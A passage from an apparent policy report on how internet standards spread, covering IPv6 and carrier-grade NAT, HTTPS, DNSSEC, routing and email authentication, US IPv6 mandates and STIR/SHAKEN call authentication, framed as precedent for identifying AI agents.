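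Huston therefore asks why anyone would restore unique addresses for every device if the internet can do without them for thirty years. IPv6 gave networks little besides those addresses, since it was no faster or more secure than IPv4. He would call the transition complete when a provider could run a viable service without IPv4, but he is unsure that the industry has a reason to reach that point. He thinks the change in architecture also explains why IPv6 use in the United States had been flat since mid-2019.

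Some readers who commented on Huston's article disputed its premise that address sharing works. One, posting as Sok Puppette, replied that it works for the web as huge companies deliver it but makes almost everything else harder. In this view, the internet is meant to let any two machines communicate without a company in the middle. Huston shared some of the disappointment but answered that nobody is in charge and that his own purchasing decisions have no effect on companies of that size. Cathal Mooney listed the remaining costs of address blocks, ever larger NAT machines, and more complicated networks. Gavin Greenwalt partly supported Huston, pointing out that a phone moving between networks keeps changing its address even under IPv6, so anyone who wants to reach it still needs a service that tracks it and confirms its identity.

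Engineers at ESnet, the US Energy Department's research network, argue that running both protocols indefinitely is harmful. ARIN's *The Nine Lives of an Early Adopter* reports their April 2026 talk to ARIN, the North American address registry. Nick Buraglio said that a device with both protocols falls back to IPv4 when IPv6 is broken, so nobody notices or repairs the fault. His colleague Inder Monga stressed the value of letting any machine reach any other, and expects AI agents to multiply the demand for addresses. Their best evidence comes from particle physics, where laboratories have been removing IPv4. In one period, ESnet carried 4.3 petabytes of traffic over IPv6 and about 0.5 over IPv4. Those laboratories move enormous files between a limited number of institutions that can agree on a protocol, so their success is weak evidence that shops or video services could do the same.

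Huston's argument explains why IPv4 will remain in use better than it explains why IPv6 keeps growing among networks that are short of addresses. For other networks, his question still applies, because neither the physics traffic nor the hidden faults give them much reason to hurry.

### Tracing a user behind a shared address

Address sharing also weakened a method that police and network operators had relied on to trace users. Websites commonly record each visitor's address and the time of the visit. When each customer had a separate public address, an investigator could take those two facts to the internet provider and learn whose connection it was. With carrier-grade NAT, the same address and time may match hundreds of customers.

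Suppose that the provider's records for one public address contain these rows:

| Public address and port | Customer | Time in use |
|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.80, port 23017 | A | 14:03:02 to 14:03:40 |
| 203.0.113.80, port 23017 | B | 14:03:41 to 14:06:10 |
| 203.0.113.80, port 23018 | C | 14:02:55 to 14:05:10 |

A website reports an attempted fraud from 203.0.113.80 at 14:03. All three customers match. If the website also recorded port 23017, the provider can rule out C, but A and B both used that port within the same minute. If the website recorded the time to the second, as 14:03:35, only A matches.

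Four months after the central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out, the IETF advised that any server that logs a visitor's address should also log the source port and a time accurate to the second (Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011, *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers*). In most cases, this adds only about six bytes to each log entry.

Seven years later, few servers followed it. O'Reilly (2018) looked into why in *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, a draft that the IETF never adopted as a standard. Many administrators didn't know that address sharing affected them. Only one of the server programs O'Reilly examined recorded the port by default, and some could do so only in a debugging mode that enlarges the logs and slows the server. Adding a field could also break the software administrators use to read their logs. The website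 has to do all this work, but benefits only if it later becomes the victim of a crime.

The provider can't make up for the missing port by logging every destination its customers contact. O'Reilly cites an estimate that such a log would take up 150 megabytes per customer per month, or 150 terabytes a month for a provider with a million customers. The log would also reveal a great deal about people's lives, and it would still fail for popular sites, where many customers behind one address connect at the same time. Identifying the customer requires matching records from the website and the provider.

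Europol's note reports that in an August 2016 survey of European cyber-investigators, 80% said they regularly had trouble attributing crimes because of carrier-grade NAT. In one case it describes, involving child sexual abuse material on a cloud service, the service had not logged enough to identify the uploader, so investigators had to look into all 50 customers who were using the address at the time. One country reported that more than half of its criminal investigations involved mobile addresses, and that in 90% of those cases the address was behind carrier-grade NAT and could not be traced to anyone.

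Europol was arguing for new legal duties on companies, and its note doesn't give the number of investigators who replied. Its percentages are therefore best taken as a sign that the problem was common. The case of the 50 customers is more telling because it shows that poor tracing can reduce privacy. Europol later warned, in an announcement that SecurityWeek quoted, that police might wrongly investigate innocent people.

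Governments are now considering laws to restore the link between addresses and customers. In April 2026, the German cabinet approved a bill that would require internet providers to record which customer had which address, and which port if several customers shared the address, and to keep these records for three months, heise online's *Cabinet initiates new data retention* reports. Providers currently keep such records for a few days, if at all, according to the German Federal Government's *Draft Law on the Introduction of IP Address Storage* (2026). The bill would require access providers, not websites, to store this data, so it would not help identify a customer behind a shared address if the website never logged the port.

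The German parliament had not voted on the bill by mid-November, when Piratenpartei's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) urged members to reject it. The party opposes storing any data about people who are not under suspicion. It also cites federal police figures based on about 66,000 suspected cases of child abuse images. Storing data for 14 days would have linked about 85% of those cases to a connection, and 26 days about 90%. The figures suggest that three months of storage may be unnecessary, although the police caution that they don't apply directly to other crimes. Elsewhere in the EU, national rules have differed widely since the EU's highest court annulled a common directive in 2014, and EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that some countries have none.

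### Blocking the wrong people

Websites also use addresses to keep out abusive traffic, for example by refusing further requests from an address that has sent too many. With carrier-grade NAT, one customer's misconduct can get hundreds of others blocked, and many ordinary visitors can look like one very busy visitor.

Giotsas and Fayed measured how often this happens. They collected about 200,000 addresses that were probably behind carrier-grade NAT, using clues such as the names operators give their equipment. They added 180,000 addresses of VPNs and proxies, which also put many users behind one address, and nearly 900,000 addresses that were not shared on this scale. They trained a model to tell the three groups apart by their traffic. It correctly classified 98% of addresses that were not in its training data, although the labels were partly inferred.

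Cloudflare's customers limited requests from addresses shared through carrier-grade NAT three times as often as requests from other addresses, although the shared addresses did not send a larger share of automated traffic. On average, bots made 7% of the requests from shared addresses and 13.1% of those from other addresses. The medians were almost equal, at 4.8% and 4.7%, and the averages differ because some unshared addresses send only bot traffic. Shared addresses probably run into limits because more people use them.

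Providers in Africa and South Asia have fewer IPv4 addresses per user and share them more heavily, because North American and European organisations received most of the large address ranges decades ago. A person in Lagos is therefore more likely than one in Toronto to be blocked because of something a stranger on the same address did. Sharing also makes an address a poor way to recognise anyone, including an AI agent.

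### Why the workaround is hard to remove

Egevang and Francis (1994) specified NAT in *The IP Network Address Translator (NAT)*, but called it "inappropriate as a long term solution" and possibly even as a short-term one. NAT was already becoming widespread when an IETF document quoted that warning six years later. By 2017, Europol was complaining that some operators used carrier-grade NAT instead of moving to IPv6 (Help Net Security, *Europol wants ISPs to aid law enforcement by dropping CGN technologies*).

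NAT first removed the urgency of replacing IPv4. Together with stricter rationing, it delayed the address shortage by more than a decade, and operators spent those years meeting demand for capacity, servers and security, which customers would pay for. When the addresses ran out, most operators knew NAT well but had little experience with IPv6.

NAT also hindered the move to IPv6, which would have made NAT unnecessary. In the 2000s, engineers tried to connect isolated IPv6 computers by wrapping their packets inside IPv4 ones. The first automatic method, 6to4, needed a public IPv4 address, so it did not work for computers behind NAT, and firewalls blocked so many of its packets that 20–30% of connections failed. Its successor, Teredo, could pass through NAT but failed about 40% of the time. According to APNIC, these failures damaged IPv6's reputation.

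Meanwhile, game and video-call developers wrote software to get past NAT, households came to rely on it as a basic firewall, and providers built systems to log its ports. A law like the German bill would add a legal duty to keep those logs. Some of the demand for NAT no longer depends on a shortage of addresses. Giotsas and Fayed found many networks that run carrier-grade NAT despite having more addresses than users, presumably because they need the spare addresses for other services. Europol reported that equipment makers had begun to sell address translation even for networks that run entirely on IPv6, where addresses are not scarce.

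A provider that wants to retire carrier-grade NAT therefore faces a second migration. It has to give every customer IPv6, supply firewalls to replace the protection NAT gave by accident, change its logging and retrain its staff, and it still has to translate for websites that have only IPv4. On two floors of ESnet's offices, every device has had only an IPv6 address for nearly six years. At first the engineers left out the translator on each device so that it wouldn't hide problems with old software. They found gaps in software, hardware and documentation, and went back to one supplier after another for fixes. The office still uses NAT64 and DNS64 to reach the IPv4-only parts of the internet.

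## Which security standards spread and which stalled

A signature on an agent's request helps a website detect an impostor. Agent signatures therefore have more in common with the standards that added security to older parts of the internet than with IPv6, which gives networks more addresses. Among those security standards, HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, now covers nearly every page that people open in Chrome, while BGPsec, which protects the routes between networks, has hardly any users.

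### Getting past the first adopters

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled how a security standard gets started. Their model assumes, like the tipping-share model of IPv6, that users adopt a standard only when they gain from it immediately, so a standard that would benefit a large group may never get its first adopter.

The IPv6 model assumed that each new adopter adds the same benefit. Ozment and Schechter assume that early adopters add more than later ones:

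B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), with Q = eᴹ − 1

Here x is the share of users who have adopted, and M is the benefit to each user once everyone has. If M = 3 and the cost of adopting is 1.5, adopting is worthwhile once x passes 18%. If the benefit instead grew linearly to the same maximum, adopting would be worthwhile only once x passed 50%. Persuading a fairly small group can therefore be enough to make adopting worthwhile for everyone else.

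Standards that prove who sent a message have an extra problem, because receivers can't safely reject unsigned messages until nearly all genuine ones are signed. Suppose a mail service receives 900 genuine messages, half of them signed, and 100 unsigned forgeries. If it rejects everything unsigned, it stops the forgeries but loses 450 genuine messages. If it accepts everything, the signatures achieve almost nothing. Once 98% of genuine messages are signed, rejecting unsigned messages loses only 18 genuine ones. Until then, the service needs a reliable way to learn which senders always sign, so that it can reject unsigned messages in their names and accept them from everyone else. A website that checks agents' signatures has a similar difficulty, because many of its unsigned requests come from people using browsers.

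Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get past the first adopters:

- **Global mandate:** an authority requires everyone to adopt and penalises those who don't.
- **Partial mandate:** an authority requires enough users to adopt that others then find it worthwhile.
- **Bundling:** developers combine the standard with something that benefits its first users.
- **Adoption within one organisation:** companies bought early fax machines to connect their own offices.
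- **Coordination:** a group agrees to adopt together.
- **Subsidy:** a sponsor lowers the cost, for example by paying for free software.

SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers securely, spread as organisations adopted it internally. A company could protect its own servers whatever others did, and the SSH command worked much like the ones it replaced. SSH programs also record which servers have proved their identity, and expect proof from those servers in future. IPsec, which can encrypt any internet traffic, was similarly adopted in private company networks. It did not spread much further, because its use in those networks gave outsiders no reason to adopt it.

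### HTTPS

HTTPS encrypts web traffic between a site and its visitors. The site proves its identity with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the site's name. The site's owner pays for this, but visitors get much of the benefit, because nobody along the way can read or alter what they send. Thaler notes that a transition is easiest when the benefits go to those who bear the costs, so HTTPS started at a disadvantage.

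In 2006, an HTTPS certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, but this requirement did not spread it much beyond shops and banks. Ozment and Schechter cite fewer than 300,000 certificates in total, compared with 40 million names under .com. HTTPS had one large advantage over IPv6. Browsers already supported it, so a site that adopted it could protect its visitors without waiting for other sites.

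The cost fell sharply in 2015, when the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (2025) began issuing free certificates through Let's Encrypt, an automated certificate authority. A program on the web server requests a certificate, proves control of the site's name, and renews the certificate before it expires. Browsers accepted these certificates from the start because IdenTrust, an authority they already trusted, had vouched for Let's Encrypt.

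Server software, large hosting platforms and delivery networks added this automation, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). Hosting companies accounted for 68% of Let's Encrypt's growth in its first year, according to *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, so many site owners probably got HTTPS without asking for it. The Internet Security Research Group's *2025 ISRG Annual Report* puts the number of websites using Let's Encrypt at 762 million, up from 492 million a year earlier.

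Browser makers also put pressure on sites that stayed unencrypted. InfoQ (2016) reported that by late 2016, push notifications, card autofill and a new payment feature worked only over HTTPS. Chrome planned to start labelling unencrypted pages "Not Secure" in January 2017 if they asked for sensitive information. But DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people can overlook a label, and that this one appeared only after the browser had made the unsafe connection. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site.

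Chrome could do this only because few such sites remained, just as the mail service could refuse non-adopters only once they were rare. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS rose from about 30–45% of Chrome's page loads in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. In a trial of the new warning, the median user saw it less than once a week, but in 2015 it would have interrupted people far more often.

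Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as a home router's. Certificate authorities can't certify these addresses because they are not unique. For public sites alone, the HTTPS share in Chrome ranges from about 97% to just over 99%, depending on the operating system. Firefox's figure is lower, at around 80% worldwide and close to 95% in the United States.

These measures overlapped, so it is hard to say which mattered most. In *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues (2025) credit free certificates and the features reserved for encrypted pages, and think higher search rankings for HTTPS sites probably helped. Leaving the choice to users achieved little. Only about two million people ever turned on a Firefox setting that requires HTTPS, and about a third of them turned it off again.

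Browsers also needed a way to identify sites that always use HTTPS, so that an attacker couldn't force an unencrypted connection. A site can now send an instruction, called HSTS, that makes the browser use only HTTPS for that site for a set period. HSTS doesn't protect the first visit, when the browser hasn't yet received the instruction, so browser makers also ship a list of about 106,000 sites whose owners have asked for HTTPS from the start.

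Browser makers still have considerable power over sites. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, published on 3 December 2026, gives sites until 15 March 2027 to replace any certificate that depends on an authority using P-256, a common type of signing key. After that, Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning.

### DNSSEC

When a browser looks up a site's address in the domain name system, an attacker who can forge the answer can send the visitor to an impostor site. DNSSEC adds signatures to these answers. The operator of the system's root signs the key for .com, the operator of .com signs the key for example.com, and the owner of example.com signs the site's address. Software that has the root's key can check each step.

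For DNSSEC to work, domain owners have to sign their records, and resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, have to validate the signatures. Ozment and Schechter compared the two groups to video rental shops and people with video recorders, who need each other. They expected government purchasing rules, subsidised software and new uses for DNSSEC to bring widespread adoption among those who would benefit, but did not know how quickly.

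Twenty years later, validation is well ahead of signing. In APNIC's measurements in recent years, roughly a third of the world's users are behind resolvers that validate. Only about 5% of .com names are signed. One company can turn on validation for millions of people, as Google did on its public resolver in 2013. Signing usually requires each domain owner, or the company that manages the name, to act. The Dutch registry offered those companies a discount for each signed name, and more than half of .nl names are now signed.

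A domain owner who signs records with DNSSEC protects only the users whose DNS resolvers check the signatures. Signing also creates a risk, because those users cannot reach the site if the owner lets the signatures expire.

The success of HTTPS has also made DNSSEC less valuable. If a forged answer sends a browser to an impostor's server, the server normally can't present a valid certificate for the real site, so the browser shows a warning. Ozment and Schechter had hoped that sites would use DNSSEC to announce that they always use HTTPS, but HSTS now lets sites do this without DNSSEC. HTTPS is partly a workaround that reduces the need for DNSSEC, as NAT did for IPv6.

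### Routing security

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach and through which other networks. BGP itself does not check whether these announcements are true. In 2008, Pakistan Telecom announced a route to some of YouTube's addresses to block the site in Pakistan, and the announcement drew in YouTube's traffic from around the world.

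Origin validation prevents many such incidents. The holder of a block of addresses uses a system called RPKI to publish a signed record naming the network allowed to announce them. Other networks check each announcement against these records and drop it if it conflicts. Origin validation requires no change to BGP's messages.

Origin validation works only if address holders publish records and other networks filter routes against them, so it could have stalled as DNSSEC signing did. But a large carrier that filters protects the customers who rely on it for routes. AT&T began dropping peers' routes that conflicted with published records in 2019, and other big carriers followed. By mid-2024, records covered more than half of IPv4 routes. Address holders had a strong reason to publish them, because a hijacked route can take all their services offline and HTTPS can't restore the connection.

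Origin validation checks only the last network on a route, so an attacker can still attract traffic by claiming a direct link to the rightful network. BGPsec, which the IETF published in 2017, is meant to stop this by having each network on the route sign the announcement. If one network doesn't take part, the networks beyond it receive an ordinary unsigned route.

*BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) simulated this attack on a map of 39,056 networks, assuming that origin validation was already in place everywhere. With origin validation alone, an average of at least 60% of networks kept sending traffic to the right destination, because the false claim adds one step to the attacker's route and networks tend to prefer short routes.

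What BGPsec could add depends on how networks choose between routes. They normally consider cost first and length second. An adopter has to decide where a signed route fits into that order, and an earlier survey had asked 100 operators where they would put it:

| Priority of a signed route | Operators choosing it | Highest possible share on the right route | Maximum gain over origin validation |
|---|---|---|---|
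| Before cost and length | 10% | About 100% | About 40 points |
| After cost, before length | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| After cost and length | 41% | 75% | 15 points |

The other operators did not answer. The maximum gains are upper limits for any set of adopters, and realistic deployments gain much less. When the 13 largest carriers and the customers at the edges of their networks all adopted BGPsec, a fifth of all networks had it, but the average gain for destinations with BGPsec was below 0.2 points unless networks put security first when choosing routes. When half of all networks adopted it, the gain across all destinations reached about 24 points, but again only if networks put security first.

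The main reason is that adopters must still accept unsigned routes, or they would lose contact with networks that don't sign theirs. In one example, a web-hosting company has a signed route to a large carrier but pays for traffic sent over it. An attacker's false, unsigned route then arrives through a neighbour that charges nothing. The company ranks routes by cost first, so it switches to the false one. Thaler warns of this danger in transitions generally, since an attacker can choose the weaker of two protocols while both are in use.

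BGPsec can harm networks that have not adopted it. If an adopter switches to a longer signed route, the genuine route through it also becomes longer for its neighbours, and a neighbour without BGPsec may choose the attacker's route instead. Lychev and colleagues found that this harm was less common than protection.

The simulations use a 2012 map and simplified business rules, but the results were similar when the researchers added more than 550,000 possible links between networks. BGPsec still has almost no deployment. Operators were also slow to adopt earlier designs, as *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) noted.

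Origin validation protects some traffic even if many networks never adopt it. Most of BGPsec's benefit appears only when every network along a route takes part and prefers the signed route. If each network on a five-network route independently had an 80% chance of having adopted BGPsec, all five would have adopted it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

### Email authentication

Email originally let anyone put any sender's address on a message. Three standards now help receivers detect forgeries. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the owner publishes the key for checking the signature. DMARC checks that a domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one the reader sees, and lets the owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail. A receiver can use that request to judge when it is safe to treat unauthenticated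 mail as forged.

A bank that adopts all three gains as soon as a few big mailbox providers check its mail, even if no other bank does. A shop that sends newsletters has less to gain, because few criminals impersonate it. Senders do the setup work, even though receivers get much of the benefit.

In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail. Google requires SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record from anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. The two companies had announced their rules on the same day, so neither had to risk being the only provider to reject mail. Thaler recommends this kind of joint timing when competitors fear losing customers to one another. Microsoft introduced similar requirements for its consumer mail services in May 2025.

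Google later reported that unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users fell by 265 billion, or 65%, in 2024. This is strong evidence that the rule changed senders' behaviour, but it does not measure fraud. The rule also allows a DMARC policy of no action, so a sender can comply without asking receivers to block forgeries of its mail.

Spammers can pass every authentication check by registering a new domain and publishing correct records for it. Cloudflare reported in 2023 that 89% of the unwanted messages it had detected passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC. Authentication makes it harder to impersonate a known bank, and it gives mailbox providers a domain whose reputation they can track. It does not show that a sender is honest, and neither will a signature from an agent operator.

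### How the five cases compare

| Standard | Who pays | Who benefits | What an early adopter gains alone | Who can press others to adopt | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Site owners, now very little | Visitors and sites | Protection for its visitors | Browser makers, card networks | About 97–99% of Chrome page loads on public sites |
| DNSSEC | Domain owners and resolver operators | Users behind validating resolvers | Protection only where the other side takes part | Registries, governments in part | About a third of users validate; about 5% of .com names have signatures |
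| Origin validation (RPKI) | Address holders and filtering networks | Both, and the filtering networks' customers | Protection wherever large carriers filter | Large carriers | Records cover more than half of IPv4 routes |
| BGPsec | Every network on a route | Networks with fully signed routes | Almost nothing | Nobody in practice | Almost none |
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Senders | Receivers and impersonated senders | Protection at providers that check | Large mailbox providers | Condition for bulk mail to Gmail, Yahoo and Microsoft's consumer services |

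The standards that spread furthest gave a partial benefit, and a few large companies could influence everyone else. BGPsec had neither advantage. Guérin's statistical study of internet standards partly supports this explanation. It found that application and security protocols were less likely to succeed if they needed internet-wide adoption and more likely to succeed if they added value to other protocols. But it also found that routing and operations protocols were more likely to succeed if they improved security, which fits BGPsec less well.

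DNSSEC is the clearest exception to the pattern. The root has been signed since 2010 and .com since 2011, so a domain owner can protect about a third of users without any other owner's help, yet few do. Owners evidently won't adopt a standard for a partial benefit that is small and already mostly provided by another standard. Even when the partial benefit is useful, as with email authentication, many senders may not adopt the standard until someone refuses their mail.

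Five cases are too few to separate the effect of partial benefits from the effect of pressure by large companies, especially since the two tend to occur together. Google and Yahoo could reject unauthenticated mail because each could check it on its own. A carrier that insisted on BGPsec would have cut itself off from most of the internet.

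## What legal mandates achieved: IPv6 orders and caller identification

Mailbox providers and browser makers changed other companies' behaviour by setting conditions for access to their users, but governments can require a standard by law. The United States ordered its own agencies to adopt IPv6 and required phone companies to authenticate caller identification. The phone rules are the nearest precedent for a law on identifying AI agents, because their main purpose is to control automated calls.

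### Federal IPv6 orders from 2005 to 2020

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises US federal agencies, issued its first IPv6 order in August 2005. Agencies had to enable IPv6 on their backbones, the main links of their networks, by 30 June 2008. An agency could comply by showing that its backbone was able to carry IPv6 packets, then keep using IPv4 for everything.

OMB's second order, in September 2010, required agencies to actually use IPv6 on their public websites, email and other outward-facing services by the end of September 2012. They had until the end of September 2014 to do the same for internal software that contacts public servers. CircleID's *Study Finds IPv6 Adoption Still Lagging in U.S. Federal Agencies* (2018) reports that many agencies still had public websites without IPv6 at the end of September 2017, five years after the deadline.

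In November 2020, OMB replaced both orders with memorandum M-21-07, *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* (Vought, 2020). It told agencies to finish the overdue work from 2010 "as soon as possible". OMB also gave up on dual stack, which it considered too complex to maintain. Agencies now had to move 20% of their networked devices to IPv6-only environments by the end of fiscal 2023, 50% by 2024 and 80% by 2025.

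The memorandum distinguishes three conditions. A product is "IPv6-capable" if its maker has implemented the protocol correctly. A system is "IPv6-enabled" once IPv6 is turned on, and "IPv6-only" once it no longer uses IPv4. The 80% target counted only IPv6-only environments, so an agency could run IPv6 on every device and still be at 0% if those devices also used IPv4.

Vought's order does not apply to national security systems, and it lets agencies keep IPv4 at the edge of their networks for members of the public who need it. An agency may also leave out a system it can't convert, if it justifies the decision and sets a date for replacing or retiring the system.

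### What agencies reached

The last deadline passed on 30 September 2025. As of that October, no agency had announced reaching 80%, according to HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, an opinion article by a former co-chair of the Federal IPv6 Task Force. This is only indirect evidence that agencies missed the target, but any agency that had met such a difficult target would have had good reason to publicise it.

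Purchasing rules had not prepared the agencies as well as OMB hoped. Since the end of 2009, the rules have required documented IPv6 capabilities in new network technology, unless an agency's chief information officer waives the requirement. Vought wanted waivers only in rare cases, with a vendor plan to add the missing capabilities. But agencies found that some products with IPv6 support could carry IPv6 traffic but lacked management functions or proper logs for it. The security and monitoring tools around these products often still depended on IPv4. Customers rarely insisted on equal support for both protocols, so vendors had little reason to provide it, and agencies had to wait.

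Budgets and staffing caused further delays. Federal News Network quotes Roat, an OMB official, as saying that agencies were already planning their fiscal 2023 budgets and that the 2025 target would take several years of work. The Energy Department began its planning by asking its laboratories in June 2021 which systems could support an IPv6-only environment (DeMar, 2021). It was also preparing a policy on exemptions and changes to the timetable.

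The HSToday article adds that agencies faced no real penalty for missing the target. A manager who turns off IPv4 takes the blame if a service fails, while the security risk of running two protocols is spread across the whole government. The article calls for public progress reports, budget incentives and a new September 2028 deadline for reaching 100%. Its author helped shape the original policy and still considers its timetable realistic, but that view is hard to reconcile with agencies' record on the 2010 order.

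The orders may have helped the commercial market for IPv6 more than they helped the agencies. Vought called the 2005 initiative a "vital catalyst" for commercial IPv6 products. That is plausible, because federal purchasing gave manufacturers a reason to add IPv6 when few other customers were ordering it. But mobile operators later created demand too, and nobody has separated the two effects.

### Mandates and address scarcity in other countries

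As a condition of their 5G licences, France required operators that won frequencies in the main 5G band to make their mobile networks compatible with IPv6 by the end of 2020. The operators needed the licences, and they could turn on IPv6 for millions of customers at once. France now has one of the world's highest rates of IPv6 use by Ford's figures, but the condition can't explain all of that, because Free, a large French provider, had begun to offer IPv6 on home connections in 2007. A shortage of IPv4 addresses doesn't explain France's large lead over Italy and Spain, because France has more IPv4 addresses per person than they do.

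In India, the shortage of IPv4 addresses probably did more to spread IPv6 than government plans did. The telecoms ministry published roadmaps in 2010 and 2013 and told public bodies to support both IPv4 and IPv6 by December 2017, then moved that deadline to June 2022. Reliance Jio opened its IPv6-based mobile network in 2016 and had to connect hundreds of millions of phones when few unused IPv4 addresses were left.

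China had a shortage of addresses and a detailed plan. In 2021, its government set targets for the end of 2025 that included 800 million active IPv6 users, with IPv6 carrying 70% of mobile traffic and 20% of fixed-network traffic in cities. Official figures show that it met them. The targets measured traffic as well as readiness, and the government could press a few state-owned carriers to meet them. China's results don't show how much the carriers would have done without the plan.

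In January 2024, the Czech government decided that the state would stop offering its online services over IPv4 on 6 June 2032. If it keeps to the date, customers of internet providers with neither IPv6 nor a translator won't be able to file their taxes online, and they will probably complain to their providers. The plan resembles the ARPANET's 1983 cutoff, except that the Czech state controls only its own services and would be shutting out its own citizens. Later governments could also postpone the date at any point before 2032.

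A shortage of IPv4 addresses isn't enough to make operators adopt IPv6. African providers are short of addresses too, yet Egypt has hardly any IPv6, since operators can keep growing by using carrier-grade NAT to put many customers behind one address. In 2012, Belgium's largest providers agreed with the authorities to limit this to 16 customers per address, to help police identify suspects. Belgium soon led the world in IPv6, although not all of its big networks adopted it.

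National rules can't explain such differences between operators in one country. A shortage of IPv4 addresses gives some operators a reason to adopt IPv6, and a mandate can give them another if it applies to them directly. The US orders applied to agencies, which make up a small part of the internet and had enough IPv4 addresses to keep using them.

### How STIR/SHAKEN authenticates a call

The phone network traditionally let the calling side set the number shown on the recipient's screen, so fraudsters could display a bank's number, a practice known as spoofing. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards from the IETF and the US phone industry, lets phone companies sign the number without new software on the caller's phone. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the US Federal Communications Commission, describes the process.

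Suppose that a clinic calls a patient:

1. The clinic's phone company, the originating carrier, checks what it knows about the clinic and its right to use the number.
2. It creates a small record containing the clinic's number, the patient's number, the time and a level of confidence, called an attestation: A, B or C.
3. It signs the record with its private key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with a link to its certificate.
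4. Any carriers in between pass the record on.
5. The patient's phone company, the receiving carrier, fetches the certificate and uses the public key in it to check the signature. It can then use the result and the attestation level to help decide whether to connect, label or block the call.

The levels have these criteria:

| Level | Does the carrier put the call onto the IP network and know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? |
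|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No, for example because the call came from abroad | No |

The customer at levels A and B may be a reseller of phone service, so the carrier may not know who is calling.

An industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority, sets the rules for obtaining certificates. A carrier must pass checks by an administrator before it can get certificates from one of 11 approved issuers. STI-GA (2026), the authority's report on the previous year, counts more than 1,900 participating providers. The smallest pay $450 a year and the largest $97,500.

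### The TRACED Act and older phone networks

Congress made call authentication a legal duty in the TRACED Act, which became law on 30 December 2019. Most large carriers had to implement STIR/SHAKEN on the IP parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. The FCC gave providers with up to 100,000 lines until June 2023. It then brought the deadline forward to June 2022 for small providers without their own network facilities, because it considered them likely sources of illegal robocalls. Later rules extended the duty to companies that bring foreign calls into the country and to the first carrier to receive an unsigned call from the originating carrier.

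The standards work only on networks that set up calls over IP. Much of the phone system still uses an older technology, time-division multiplexing (TDM), whose call-setup messages have no room for the signed record. If a call starts on an IP network, crosses one TDM link and returns to IP, the signature is lost. The next carrier can sign the call again, but only at level C, because it doesn't know the caller.

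As with BGPsec, a single link that can't carry signatures undoes the work of every other carrier on the route.

The Act exempts TDM networks as long as they can't carry the signatures. A carrier can sign every call, send it over a TDM link that drops the signature, and still comply. The debt collectors' trade association ACA International and other groups told the FCC that scammers deliberately send calls over TDM links to remove the signatures. Carriers may also choose these links simply because they are cheaper.

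### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature that month, more than five years after the first deadline. TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its figures come from hundreds of phone companies that use it. The August share was the highest TransNexus had recorded. The share had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, which TransNexus blamed partly on TDM links.

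Carriers vary widely around this average. TNS (2026), another supplier of call-analysis services, reports that the seven largest US carriers sign about 85% of the traffic they exchange with other carriers, compared with about 20% for smaller carriers. The large carriers' share rose by only one percentage point in a year.

TransNexus also counts robocalls at each attestation level. Applied to 10,000 calls, its August figures give roughly this picture:

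| Attestation | Calls | Robocalls | Robocall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,380 | 54 | 1.6% |
| B | 570 | 22 | 3.8% |
| C | 800 | 62 | 7.8% |
| No level listed | 5,250 | 182 | 3.5% |
| All calls | 10,000 | 320 | 3.2% |

The group with no level listed consists mostly of unsigned calls, plus about 730 signed calls that TransNexus doesn't assign to a level.

By this estimate, about 43% of robocalls have an attestation and 17% have one at level A. Robocalls make up 2.9% of calls with an attestation and 3.5% of calls without one, so the presence of an attestation does little to help a carrier identify them. The level is more useful, since a C-level call is nearly five times as likely as an A-level call to be a robocall.

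### False and misleading attestations

A-level attestations are much more common in samples of illegal calls. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls have level A. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had level A or B. These samples concentrate on fraud, while TransNexus's count may include lawful automated calls, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But an A-level attestation on a spoofed number is always wrong, because the carrier has vouched for the caller's right to use that number.

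The best-known case involved calls that used AI to imitate President Joe Biden's voice before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024. Lingo Telecom gave level A to 3,978 of these calls, although their number was spoofed. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that it would use only numbers associated with itself.

Calls from invalid numbers are another test, since nobody can have a right to use such a number. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest carriers gave level A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave it to 57% of theirs. These figures also come from TNS, in comments to the FCC.

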